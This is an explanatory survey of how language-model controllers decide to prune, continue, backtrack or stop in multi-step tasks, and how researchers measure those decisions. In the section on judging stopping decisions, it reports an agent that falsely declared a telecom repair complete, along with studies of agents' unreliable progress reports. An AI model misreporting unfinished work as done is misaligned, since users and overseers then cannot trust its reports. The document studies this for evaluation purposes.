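# How reliable are language models at deciding when to prune, continue, backtrack or stop in their own multi-step work?

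## What does it mean for a language model to control its own workflow?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it. Developers now give these models work that takes many steps, such as repairing software or researching a question across dozens of documents. Unlike writing a single answer, this work requires deciding which lines of inquiry to continue or drop, whether to go back after an early mistake, and when to stop. The part of a system that makes these decisions is called the controller. In many current systems, the controller is a language model, often the same one that does the work. Most direct tests of how well models make these decisions date from 2026.

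### The control loop

Suppose that the average wait at a clinic has risen from 20 minutes to 35, and the manager gives a language model access to the clinic's records and asks for the reason. The model splits the problem into five sub-questions. An hour later they stand like this:

- Did more patients come? The appointment log shows the same number every month, so the answer is no.
- Did the clinic lose staff? One nurse left in June, and the model has begun reading overtime records to see how the others coped.
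- Did consultations get longer? The model has read 20 of 200 consultation notes and found no clear change.
- Did the booking software that the clinic installed in May upset the schedule? The model has not looked yet.
- Did the clinic change how it records arrival times? So far this is only a guess.

Each sub-question is a branch, meaning one partial line of reasoning, questioning or action. The frontier is the set of branches open for work at a given moment. Here it has four branches, because the question about patient numbers is already settled from the log.

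The work then runs in a loop. The model proposes next steps, such as pulling the schedule for May or reading another twenty notes. The model, or a separate prompt, assesses each candidate, often by giving it a priority score, which is a number or label for how soon to pursue it. The controller picks a move, and the system carries it out, adds the result to the record of the run, and starts again with a slightly different frontier.

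A decision point is the moment when the controller picks its next move, and it has four options. Pruning means dropping a branch and doing no more work on it in that run; the controller might prune the arrival-time guess as far-fetched. Continuing means giving a branch its next step, such as reading the next twenty notes. Backtracking means returning to an earlier state and trying another branch from there. For example, the controller might leave the overtime records, return to the list of sub-questions and start on the one about booking. Stopping means ending the run and giving the manager an answer.

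Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey, write this choice as a problem in statistical decision theory. At step t the controller holds a belief b over the possible true states s of the problem. Each action a carries a loss L(s, a) that depends on which state is the true one, and the controller should take the action with the lowest expected loss:

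a* = arg min over a of E[L(s, a)], with s drawn from b.

The survey's list of actions (commit, verify, branch, roll back, abstain) is slightly different, but the same logic applies. A good choice requires an accurate belief about which branches are still viable and a sense of how bad each mistake would be. The formula describes an ideal. According to the survey, current models do not hold an explicit belief of this kind or update it by Bayes' rule. Systems usually rely instead on a score that a model wrote when prompted for one.

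Systems often use a simple rule to prune based on such scores. The system expands every branch on the frontier, scores the results with a function V, keeps the B highest and discards the rest. It can therefore discard a branch just because B others scored higher in that round, even if it found no fault in that branch.

### Tree of Thoughts

In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Programs that search this way need a heuristic, a rule for estimating how promising a partial solution is. Programmers wrote the heuristic by hand for the chess machine Deep Blue, while the Go program AlphaGo learned its own from data. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead prompted GPT-4 to reason in words about each partial solution and rate it. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search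 Problem* (Sharon, 2026) maps the parts of this method onto the older theory, with the model's self-assessment as the heuristic.

One of the test problems was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one route is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. After each intermediate equation, the model rated the chance of reaching 24 with the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". With 5, 5 and 14 left, a quick trial finds 5 + 5 + 14 = 24. With 1, 2 and 3 left, the numbers are too small. The researchers sampled each rating three times and combined the results, since a single rating might mislead.

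Ratings suit problems where one can judge whether a position can still lead to a solution. For a creative writing task, where a plan can't be rated "impossible", Yao and colleagues used votes. The model wrote five plans, compared them side by side in five separate votes, and continued with the plan that got the most votes.

Two standard search procedures used these judgements to decide what to do next. Breadth-first search advances all the surviving branches together. In the Game of 24, it kept the five best-rated positions after each equation and permanently dropped the others. In the clinic example, with room for two, it would keep the two most promising sub-questions after every round. Depth-first search follows the best-rated branch until it reaches a finished answer or a rating falls below a threshold. It then prunes that part of the tree, backtracks to the parent position and tries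 the next candidate.

In both cases, GPT-4 supplied the ratings and ordinary code applied a fixed rule to choose the next step, so the model did not fully decide what happened next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the method's "fixed expansion policy". The model's errors still mattered because the code used its ratings without checking them.

On 100 fairly hard Games of 24, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out a single line of reasoning. About 60% of those attempts had already failed after the first equation, which the model could not go back and change. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when it kept one position per step and 74% when it kept five. Keeping five apparently helped because, on many games, the position GPT-4 rated highest was the wrong one to keep, and the search could still recover from a lower-rated one.

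The crosswords were harder and more informative. Depth-first search filled each of 20 five-by-five grids one word at a time. After every word, the model checked the remaining clues against the letters already in place. If it labeled any clue impossible to fill, the search pruned that branch and backtracked. The method got 60% of words right, compared with 15.6% for chain of thought, and solved 4 of the 20 puzzles. Yao and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

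Without backtracking, the search got only 20% of words. When pruning was removed instead, the share of correct words fell to 41.5%, presumably because the search was limited to 100 steps and now spent many of them on hopeless grids. Yet the unpruned search found the complete solution to 4 puzzles, 3 of which the pruning version had failed to solve within the limit. It output only one of the four, because a crude rule selected the deepest grid reached as the final output. Pruning failed partly because small crosswords use many rare words, some of which GPT-4 didn't recognize. It took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda" and so judged correct grids to be impossible. Twenty puzzles are far too few to establish a rate, but they show that pruning can raise the average score and still discard some correct answers.

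These results are from May 2023, and the same procedure does better with later models. *MDToC* (2025) reports that Tree of Thoughts scored 88% on the Game of 24 with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, while chain of thought still scored only 9%. Because the same model proposes the equations and rates them, we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from better ratings. The search method in *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reaches 81% on the game with fewer tokens, the units in which models read and write text, than Tree of Thoughts.

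### Where control can sit

Tree of Thoughts puts control in a separate prompt. One call to the model proposes steps, another scores them, and anyone can read the scores afterwards. A recent successor, *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives control to a second model, a small controller trained to read the first model's reasoning as it is produced. At paragraph breaks, the controller picks one of four instructions: carry on, reason more concisely, skip to the essential steps, or conclude. The reasoning model stays unchanged. With one 7-billion-parameter reasoner, the controller raised average accuracy by 4.7 points and cut output length by about half.

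A model can also control its workflow within its own reasoning text. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, in which they try an approach, express doubt about it, drop it and start another. They learn to do this in training, and no outside code makes these moves for them. Cai and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose developers rewarded it for answers that a program could check, as evidence that a model can do some of the checking and revising itself. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes a related method, in which developers run an explicit search, keep the good paths and train the model on them.

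The same choices and mistakes then occur within one stream of text. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on two sets of the Game of 24. It solved 73% of the easier set and 27% of the harder one. Its arithmetic was correct, but it failed by wrongly deciding that no solution existed. In a March 2025 follow-up, some newer models had the opposite problem and continued in seemingly endless chains until they crashed or gave up. The problem has persisted, and *Prune to Probe* (2026) starts from the observation that reasoning models often keep generating after they have produced an answer.

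A model's text may not show its decisions, either. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that does its intermediate work in internal numerical states instead of writing it down. They decoded its leading answer at each step and found that in 32% of cases it settled on one candidate and then turned back to another. Their model has an unusual design, so the figure is little evidence about ordinary reasoning models, but it does show that a model can backtrack without writing out its reasoning.

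The third location, and the most common in commercial products for coding and office work, is the agent loop. An agent is a model that can call tools. It writes a structured request, such as a command to run or a file to open, and the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result. In the loop that Anthropic documents for its own agent software, its Claude model receives a prompt, responds with text, tool calls or both, gets the results back, and repeats until it produces a response with no tool calls. Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix failing tests in a file. On the first turn, Claude runs the tests and three fail. On the second, it reads the code. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it writes that the bug is fixed and calls no tools, so the run ends.

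That run ended because Claude wrote its closing sentence without making a tool call. The basic loop would have ended the same way if the tests had still been failing. In the clinic example, a model that writes "waits rose because a nurse left" without asking for another file has made a stopping decision, whether or not it wrote anything about whether to stop.

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes much the same cycle. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for the company's Copilot coding agent, describes the division of control more explicitly, calling the software "purely mechanical" and the model "the decision-maker for when to stop". The software always sends a signal when the loop ends, and the model can send a separate one declaring the task complete. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, a model that stops without declaring the task complete gets an automatic message telling it to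 keep working.

Developers can have a second model judge whether the work is finished. In Anthropic's coding tool, the user can set a finishing condition with a goal command. After each turn, a separate, smaller model decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. This model is a transcript-only judge, meaning that it reads the conversation but cannot run commands or open files to check the work.

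### What ends a run in practice

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed 17 widely used frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. They examined what determines whether each framework's loop continues or stops, and where that signal comes from. In 13 of the 17, the model generates the signal. In three, the framework's own code computes it from stored state or a counter. The documentation for the last, CrewAI, gives a cap on the number of rounds but no rule for normal completion, and the researchers left it unclassified.

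| Signal | What the software looks for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text marker | An agreed phrase in the model's output | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| No tool calls | A reply that requests no tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain |
| Terminal tool | A call to a special "finish" tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic) |
| Typed state | An event or condition in the framework's own records | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify |
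| Hard cap | A limit on rounds or spending | Semantic Kernel (five rounds by default) |

Many frameworks combine these, most often a signal from the model with a cap as a backup. A cap limits spending, but reaching it doesn't show whether the task is done. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than by sampling, and defaults change between releases, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate of market share. They count a reply without a tool call as a signal from the model because the model generated it, but this is a judgement call, since the missing tool call may not reflect any decision to stop.

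The objection has some force, because the rule treats every plain-text reply, even a passing remark, as a stop signal. In the same researchers' trial runs with this rule, 45.5% stalled because the agent replied in text when it should have acted, which handed control to a user who had nothing to add. The run's record can then be misleading. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a text reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "FINISHED", which the code elsewhere defines as having completed the task. A different part of the program assigns a separate "STUCK" status. The researchers' main experiments, which test whether models report their own progress correctly, give further reason to doubt such signals.

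### Four ways to be wrong

Suppose the clinic's real problem is the booking software, which has been giving two patients the same nine o'clock slot since May. The controller can go wrong in four ways.

A false prune drops a branch that could have led to the correct result. The model makes this error if it drops the booking question because the supplier's notes describe the update as minor. Wasted continuation is spending further steps on a branch that cannot lead to the correct result, such as reading on through the overtime records although waits began to rise in May and the nurse left only in June. A premature stop ends the work before the goal is met or before there is enough evidence, as when the model blames the nurse's departure without opening the schedule. Over-persistence is continuing after the evidence shows that further steps will not help. The model does this if it has found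 and confirmed the double bookings but still reads the remaining 180 consultation notes.

Cai and colleagues warn that when branch scores are unreliable, a search may both prune valid paths early and explore invalid ones at length.

But wrongly pruning a branch can do much more harm than checking it needlessly. Let p be the chance that a branch holds the answer, c the effort of checking it, and M the harm from missing the answer, with c and M measured in the same units. If checking would show whether the branch holds the answer, and no other branch leads to that answer, pruning is worthwhile only when p × M is less than c. Suppose that opening the schedule takes one unit of effort and that a wrong diagnosis, which might lead the clinic to hire a nurse it doesn't need, does fifty units of harm. The controller should then drop the booking question only if the chance that it holds the answer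 is below 2%, so even an unpromising branch with a 5% chance is well worth checking. A controller that ranks branches correctly can still prune far too much if it doesn't account for M.

Small risks also add up over a long run. If each of ten decision points carries an independent 5% chance of dropping the one branch that matters, that branch survives all ten only about 60% of the time. The loss is hard to notice because a false prune or premature stop can leave a short run with a plausible answer, whereas wasted steps increase the bill.

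A controller still needs to prune and stop sometimes. The crossword search did worse overall without pruning, because it spent part of a fixed budget on dead branches instead of live ones. Extra work can also spoil a good result. Wen and colleagues note that reasoning models may drift away from an initially correct solution after long deliberation, and in the Numberland follow-up the models seemed to make more mistakes as their chains grew longer. If an agent has access to real systems, a needless step may also change a file or send a message.

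Wen and colleagues hold that more computation is worthwhile only while its expected benefit outweighs the resources it uses. They trained their controller with a reward that reflects how unequal the errors are. A correct run earns a fixed reward plus a bonus for brevity, measured against the other correct runs on the same problem. An incorrect run gets a fixed penalty whatever its length, so the controller gains nothing by giving up early.

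## How can anyone tell whether a control decision was right?

Suppose the controller in the clinic example drops the question about the booking software. To score that choice, a tester needs a reference decision, which the test treats as right and which is set independently of the controller's answer. Someone who already knows about the double bookings can see that the controller should have kept the question open. Researchers rarely have that knowledge in real tasks, so they have to establish the reference decision another way, and what the score means depends on the method they use.

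With every method, the reference usually comes from hindsight, whereas the controller had only the evidence available at the time. If the booking question had a 1% chance of holding the answer, dropping it was sensible given the trade-off described earlier, but a test would record a false prune if the answer turned out to be there. One such case is weak evidence against a controller. A rate over many cases is much better evidence, because if the branches a controller puts at 1% hold the answer 20% of the time, it is clearly misjudging them.

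### Solving the problem exhaustively

Ordinary code can try every sequence of moves in a small puzzle. The four numbers in a Game of 24 puzzle allow at most 3,888 sequences of operations (36 first moves, then 18, then 6), so a program can quickly label every position as live if some sequence from it reaches 24, or dead if none does.

*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for safer pruning, illustrates such labels with the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. Suppose a model gives average scores of 82 to the position (7, 8, 12), 80 to (7, 8, 2) and 76 to (4, 7, 1). Only the last is live, because 4 × (7 − 1) = 24. A rule that keeps the two best-scored positions would therefore discard the only route to the answer, and the exhaustive labels would reveal the mistake.

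Qian and colleagues call a candidate valid if at least one way of completing it passes a checker. When no candidate on the frontier is valid, pruning can't lose anything, so those frontiers shouldn't be included in a count of false prunes. Their test on the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of points, used a stricter standard. Only the continuation that belongs to the best tour counted as correct, so a branch leading to a slightly longer tour would count as a miss. A controller may therefore do well when judged on whether it keeps candidates that can still succeed, but badly when judged on whether it keeps the best one.

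Exhaustive labels are the most reliable reference, but they require complete rules and a manageable number of possibilities, and the clinic's records have neither. They also establish only that an answer is reachable in principle. If reaching it takes a step that the model would never produce, the branch is useless to that model despite its label.

### Running many continuations from the same state

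What this particular agent would achieve from a given point can be measured by letting it try. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did so for 47 failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each repair. They rebuilt the state of the files at chosen steps and let the agent carry on from there repeatedly, with whatever was left of its 100-step budget. The share of these continuations that passed the tests is an estimate of what they call the prefix value:

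V(h) = probability of success, given the history h, this agent and the remaining budget.

If V falls from 0.6 to 0 across one step, that step ended the agent's chance of success, even if it looks harmless in the transcript. Judging a control decision also requires comparing V with the chance of success under the other options. In Shen and colleagues' analysis, restarting is worthwhile when the chance of success for a fresh run, limited to the remaining steps, is higher than V. If V is 20%, continuing is better than a restart with a 10% chance of success, but worse than one with a 40% chance.

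The method needs many samples, about 331 continuations for each failed run, because small samples can mislead. A state with a true 20% chance of success will still produce eight failures in eight continuations about one time in six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) gives the same warning about training data built from a handful of continuations, since another round of sampling could give a different count. Shen and colleagues therefore declared a point of no return only where the upper 95% confidence limit on V was at most 15%, at that step and every later one. Eight failures in eight continuations give a limit of about 25%, which is too high, while 24 failures in 24 lower it to about 10%.

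Identifying the single worst step is much harder. In simulations based on the measured values, the full procedure found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances of success fell gradually over several steps, so often no single step stood out.

Since V depends on the agent, it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct. As *SCAN* (2025) explains, sampled continuations measure the potential of the model that completes them, which may repair a wrong step or fail after a correct one. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) shows this difference in a related task, training models to judge mathematical reasoning. Judges trained on continuation-based labels did best at choosing among eight finished answers and worst at finding the erroneous step in a solution, while judges trained on human labels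 showed the opposite pattern. A pruning decision depends on a branch's chance of success, so continuations are well suited to evaluating it, provided that they come from the model that will do the work.

The state also has to be reproducible. Shen and colleagues could not replay about a quarter of the runs they tried, because some commands printed different values each time. The share of runs that can't be replayed would presumably be much higher on a live website or with a real customer.

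### Injecting a fault and reading the state

Researchers can also cause the problem deliberately. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from runs in which an agent had succeeded and inserted a fault at a known place, such as a premature stop or a pointless loop. The team kept only faults that made the task fail and checked the results by hand, which left 303 runs. They therefore know which fault caused each failure, whereas an early mistake in a natural run may do no harm, because capable agents often repair it later.

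The choice of reference can greatly change a score. When GPT-5.1 searched runs step by step for the failure, it picked the labelled step in 25% of one set of natural failures, where the label marks the first mistake, and in 1% of the runs with injected faults. The two sets also differ in length and type of task, so the labelling rule can't explain the whole gap. Injection also covers only the faults that someone thought to inject, which may be easier or harder to notice than the ones agents make on their own.

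Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, introduced faults into the environment of question-answering agents by replacing some of their search results with paragraphs on unrelated topics. Sometimes the search tool failed permanently, sometimes it recovered after one, two or three bad results, and sometimes it worked at first and then broke. With this mix, neither quitting at the first bad result nor never quitting is a good policy.

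Researchers who inject a fault into a tool know whether the tool will recover, but an agent looking at one irrelevant paragraph can't. The agent's best decision therefore depends on how often tools recover in the test. The researchers choose that proportion, and a higher one would favour agents that keep trying.

A tester can often judge a decision to stop by checking whether the work is done. Wang and colleagues, who tested models' progress reports, replayed each conversation up to the point of interest in a fresh copy of a simulated environment and checked the environment's state before reading the model's report. One agent working on a telecom fault declared the task complete when the connection ran at 27.5 megabits per second. The agent was wrong to stop because the task required at least 200.

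The state shows that work remains, but not that more work would have succeeded, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that this agent would have fixed the connection. The state also doesn't show some distinctions, such as whether an agent is still gathering information or is ready to act. In both cases the agent has changed nothing yet, so the researchers accepted either report at those points.

### Asking people

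Many research and office tasks have no checker and no state that can be replayed, so people have to judge the decisions themselves. How often they agree depends heavily on what they are judging. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether computer-using agents had fully completed their tasks, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), students named the step that caused a failure. Across 310 pairs of labels, the two labels matched in only 40.3% and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

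Even high raw agreement can be empty. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same instructions to mark which of 56 agent actions called for an intervention. One marked eight actions, another marked six, and they had three in common. They gave the same verdict on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%. But both left most actions unmarked, and two people marking at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far observed agreement pₒ exceeds the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

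κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.35.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The other two pairs of annotators got 0.09 and −0.18, and the three annotators never all marked the same action. The study is tiny, but deciding when to intervene is closer to a control decision than most labelling tasks are, and these annotators barely agreed on when to intervene.

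A stricter procedure seems to help. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) traced the error backwards from the failing test, with access to the reference solution and the working environment, and reached a kappa of 0.73 on which step was critical. But published agreement figures can overstate how reliable the labels are. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 for one set of coding runs, after removing 24 of the original 110 because all three annotators chose different steps. A controller may well struggle on those same runs.

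Annotators can also agree and still be wrong about which steps mattered. Shen and colleagues had four language models mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measured the agent's chance of success just before and after the marked steps. The chance did not drop at 64 of the 95 steps they tested, or at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had marked. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, gave identical answers on 52 of 57 runs, but each also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Their agreement probably reflects how similar the models are. Such labels record what looks like a mistake to a reader. They are useful for explaining a failure but are a poor guide to when the agent should have backtracked.

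### From single decisions to rates

A tester who has a reference can count the right and wrong decisions. In a hypothetical test with 100 branches, 20 can reach the answer. The controller correctly prunes 60 of the 80 that cannot and wrongly prunes 4 of the 20 that can.

| | Pruned | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reach the answer | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Cannot reach it | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

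The controller correctly pruned 60 dead branches and kept 16 live ones, so its accuracy is 76%. A controller that prunes everything is right about all 80 dead branches and scores 80%, although it never finds an answer. It scores higher because most branches are dead and accuracy gives mistakes about dead and live branches equal weight.

Two other figures are more useful. The false-prune rate is the share of live branches that the controller drops, here 4 of 20, or 20%. It is 100% for the controller that prunes everything. The precision of pruning is the share of pruned branches that were dead, here 60 of 64, or 94%.

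Precision depends on what share of branches are dead. In this example, pruning every branch would already give a precision of 80%. Suppose the controller still prunes 75% of dead branches and 20% of live ones, but on a test where half the branches are live. Its precision falls to 79%, though it is no worse at telling live branches from dead ones. If a paper reports only precision, a large proportion of dead branches can therefore hide a serious false-prune rate.

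The false-prune rate measures the error that matters most, but it uses only the live branches, so it may be imprecise even in a test with 100 branches. If 20 branches are live and the model wrongly prunes 4 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%.

The effect of false prunes also depends on how the branches are grouped. If all 100 belong to one problem, 16 routes to the answer remain and the four false prunes may do no harm. If they come from 20 problems, each with five branches of which only one leads to the answer, the controller has made four problems unsolvable. Qian and colleagues therefore count a whole run as successful if the controller keeps at least one valid continuation at every frontier that has one.

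### What a controller has to beat

None of these rates shows whether the controller was worth using. For that, a test needs baselines, which are simple policies run on the same problems.

Comparing the controller with random pruning at the same rate shows whether it can tell which branches are live. Dropping 64 of the 100 branches at random would lose about 13 of the 20 live ones, so losing only 4 takes some skill. A policy of always continuing makes no false prunes but follows all 100 branches, so comparing the controller with it shows what pruning saves and loses. In the version with 20 problems, the controller avoids 64 checks and misses four answers, so pruning is worthwhile only if a missed answer is less than 16 times as bad as an extra check. In the clinic example, a missed answer counts as much as 50 checks, so the manager would do better never to prune. Comparing the controller with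 a fixed budget, such as the same number of steps for every problem, shows whether the model's judgement improves on a simple limit.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows why a good-looking result needs such a comparison. The study tested pruning inside a looped model, which passes each piece of text through the same layers several times. Kirin split the model's computation into branches by slightly altering its internal state. A probe, a small classifier trained to read those states, selected which branches would continue, up to eight at a time. On nine tasks that were not in the probe's training data, the best branch survived 96 of 99 pruning decisions (97%).

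But the branches hardly differed. On 35 of the 48 tasks in the full study, every branch ended with the same reward, so any pruning would have kept a best one. Only about five tasks could have distinguished the probe from random pruning, and Kirin concludes that the data can't show whether it did better than chance. The 99 decisions look like a fair-sized sample, but almost none of them tested the probe. (Since the controller was a classifier and not a model asked to choose, the result bears on how to design a test and not on how well language models prune.)

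Kirin then ran a better test on 180 harder logic questions. The model started six answers to each question, the probe kept two after the first 80 tokens, and it chose between those two once they were complete. This method got 45.6% of the questions right, which was better than 95% of random prunings at the same budget, so the probe's early choices carried information. Finishing three answers and letting the same probe pick one got 40.6%. The difference of 5 points has an interval from −2.2 to 12.2, so there may be no real difference, and pruning used slightly more text, at 868 tokens per question against 814.

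*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested several kinds of tree search on mathematics problems, using a trained scorer to guide them. None outperformed a similar baseline, which was to write a number of complete answers and keep the one the scorer rated highest, although the searches used considerably more computation.

Simple baselines don't always perform best. Using their recorded runs, Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting when a fresh start first became clearly better would raise the agent's success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Always restarting at step 10 lowered success by 7 points, partly because it threw away runs that were going well. Comparing the two shows that the benefit came from the timing of the restarts rather than from restarting itself.

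### Frozen decision points and live runs

These were calculations from saved runs. In a frozen test, researchers save the history up to a decision point and give it to every controller. They can set the reference answer before any controller answers, as Wang and colleagues do in StageIF, their scripted test of progress reports. They can also ask again to measure the flip rate, which is how often a controller changes its verdict on the same input. The drawbacks are that the decision has no consequences and that the model may be reading a history it would never have produced.

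In a live run, each decision affects the ones that follow, which can distort the score. Suppose a controller starts by pruning the only branch that can lead to the answer. Its next nine prunes are all correct because none of the remaining branches can lead there. It scores 90% even though it has no chance of finding the answer after its first decision. The same controller might score far lower on ten frozen decision points, each with a branch that can still lead to the answer.

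The opposite problem arises when researchers tune a method on saved runs and then use it to control live ones. Qian and colleagues recorded how far valid branches fell behind the top score in searches by an existing controller, and used these gaps to set a cutoff with a statistical guarantee of keeping a valid branch. The guarantee holds for runs of the original controller. Once the new cutoff removes branches, the search reaches positions that the original controller might never have visited, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

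So a result from frozen data needs to be checked with live runs. Shen and colleagues did this with 240 real restarts at the points their analysis had picked. They had predicted that 45% would succeed, and 39% did. The prediction was probably a little high because they had selected the points where a restart looked most favourable. Restarting still did better than continuing the original runs, which would have succeeded in only 26% of cases.

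### Why final success is not enough

Users care about how many tasks a system completes, but that number reflects the quality of the work and luck as well as the controller's decisions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one agent completed its task even though both of its mid-task reports named the wrong stage. Conversely, when a controller correctly gives up on an impossible task, the task still counts as a failure. Cai and colleagues add that a score for the final answer can't identify which part of the control loop went wrong, and they recommend controlled disturbances, tests of recovery, and comparisons at equal computing budgets.

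Stopping decisions are the hardest to judge by outcome, because different reasons for stopping can produce the same answer. For example, suppose three agents each have eight searches and a broken search tool. The first always answers after its fifth search, the second waits until its search budget is nearly gone, and the third stops once it has seen enough useless results. If all three then answer from memory, they get the same questions right, so their success rates are identical even though only the third stopped because of what its searches returned.

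Zhang and colleagues found nearly this situation in practice. When they told the model Qwen3-8B how many actions it had left, it succeeded on 46.4% of questions, averaged over the different patterns of tool failure. When the software running it instead forced an answer after the model had judged five results in a row useless, it succeeded on 47.4%. The two arrangements look interchangeable on those figures.

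The researchers then doubled the budget from 8 actions to 16. Models that knew their budget had been responding to the deadline, since they now answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They also used the broken tool about twice as much without getting more questions right. Under the software's rule, the stopping point did not change. Another test can distinguish responses to evidence from responses to the deadline without changing the budget, by comparing how often an agent stops at the same step after different evidence.

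## Does the same controller decide the same way twice?

Suppose the manager saves the clinic model's notes after an hour, then uses them to start ten fresh sessions, asking the model in each whether to drop the question about the booking software. It answers "keep" eight times and "prune" twice. The evidence was the same each time, so some of the answers must be wrong. If the manager asks only once, there is a one-in-five chance that the model drops the branch that holds the answer.

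Most research on this problem tests language models as judges of finished answers, usually by having them pick the better of two. Only a few studies have repeatedly run agents that choose their own steps. Judges and controllers both read some text and then make a short choice. But a controller also has to predict what further work would find, so figures for judges are only a rough guide to how controllers behave.

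### Measuring consistency

The flip rate shows how often a model departs from its own usual verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, calculates it from N repetitions of the same question:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / N.

For the ten clinic sessions, that is 1 − 8/10 = 20%.

The consistency rate is the share of items that get the same verdict when each is judged twice. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) uses this measure for judges of computer code. If a model answers "keep" 80% of the time, two runs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A flip rate of 20% and a consistency rate of 68% can therefore describe the same behaviour, so published figures are easy to misread without checking which measure they use.

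Both measures can look good just because one verdict is rare, as raw agreement did for the annotators who left most actions unmarked. Suppose a controller reviews 100 branches twice and prunes ten each time, but only five of the ten are the same. Its consistency rate is 90%, but two random selections of ten would give 82% on average, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.44. Kappa is more informative here because half of the branches pruned in the first review survived the second.

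### Why verdicts change

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each at temperature 1 and 10 times each at temperature 0. The average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so some flips may be due to the order rather than chance.

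Even at temperature zero, a model's output is often not fully repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers round off when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

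The company sent a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds with these routines instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fix in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. A controller that reasons at length before deciding presumably has more chances to diverge in this way than one that answers in a single word.

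Rewording the prompt can also change the verdict. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions and both judges, and the majority verdict differed in 5 of the 20 cases. Repeating one prompt can't reveal this problem, because agreement across the repeated samples measures only the random variation in how the model generates text (Zhu, 2026, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*). In an agent, the prompt usually contains the model's own notes, which it words differently in each run, so two runs with the same findings may give the controller different text.

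The order of the options has a separate effect, which *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) isolates. Four small judges each read 100 pairs of answers twice in the same order and did not change a single verdict. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges changed between 19 and 47 verdicts. Larger models are less sensitive to order but still affected by it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that swapping changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model they tested and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7. If the software re-sorts the frontier after every round, a controller could prune a different branch even when there is no new information.

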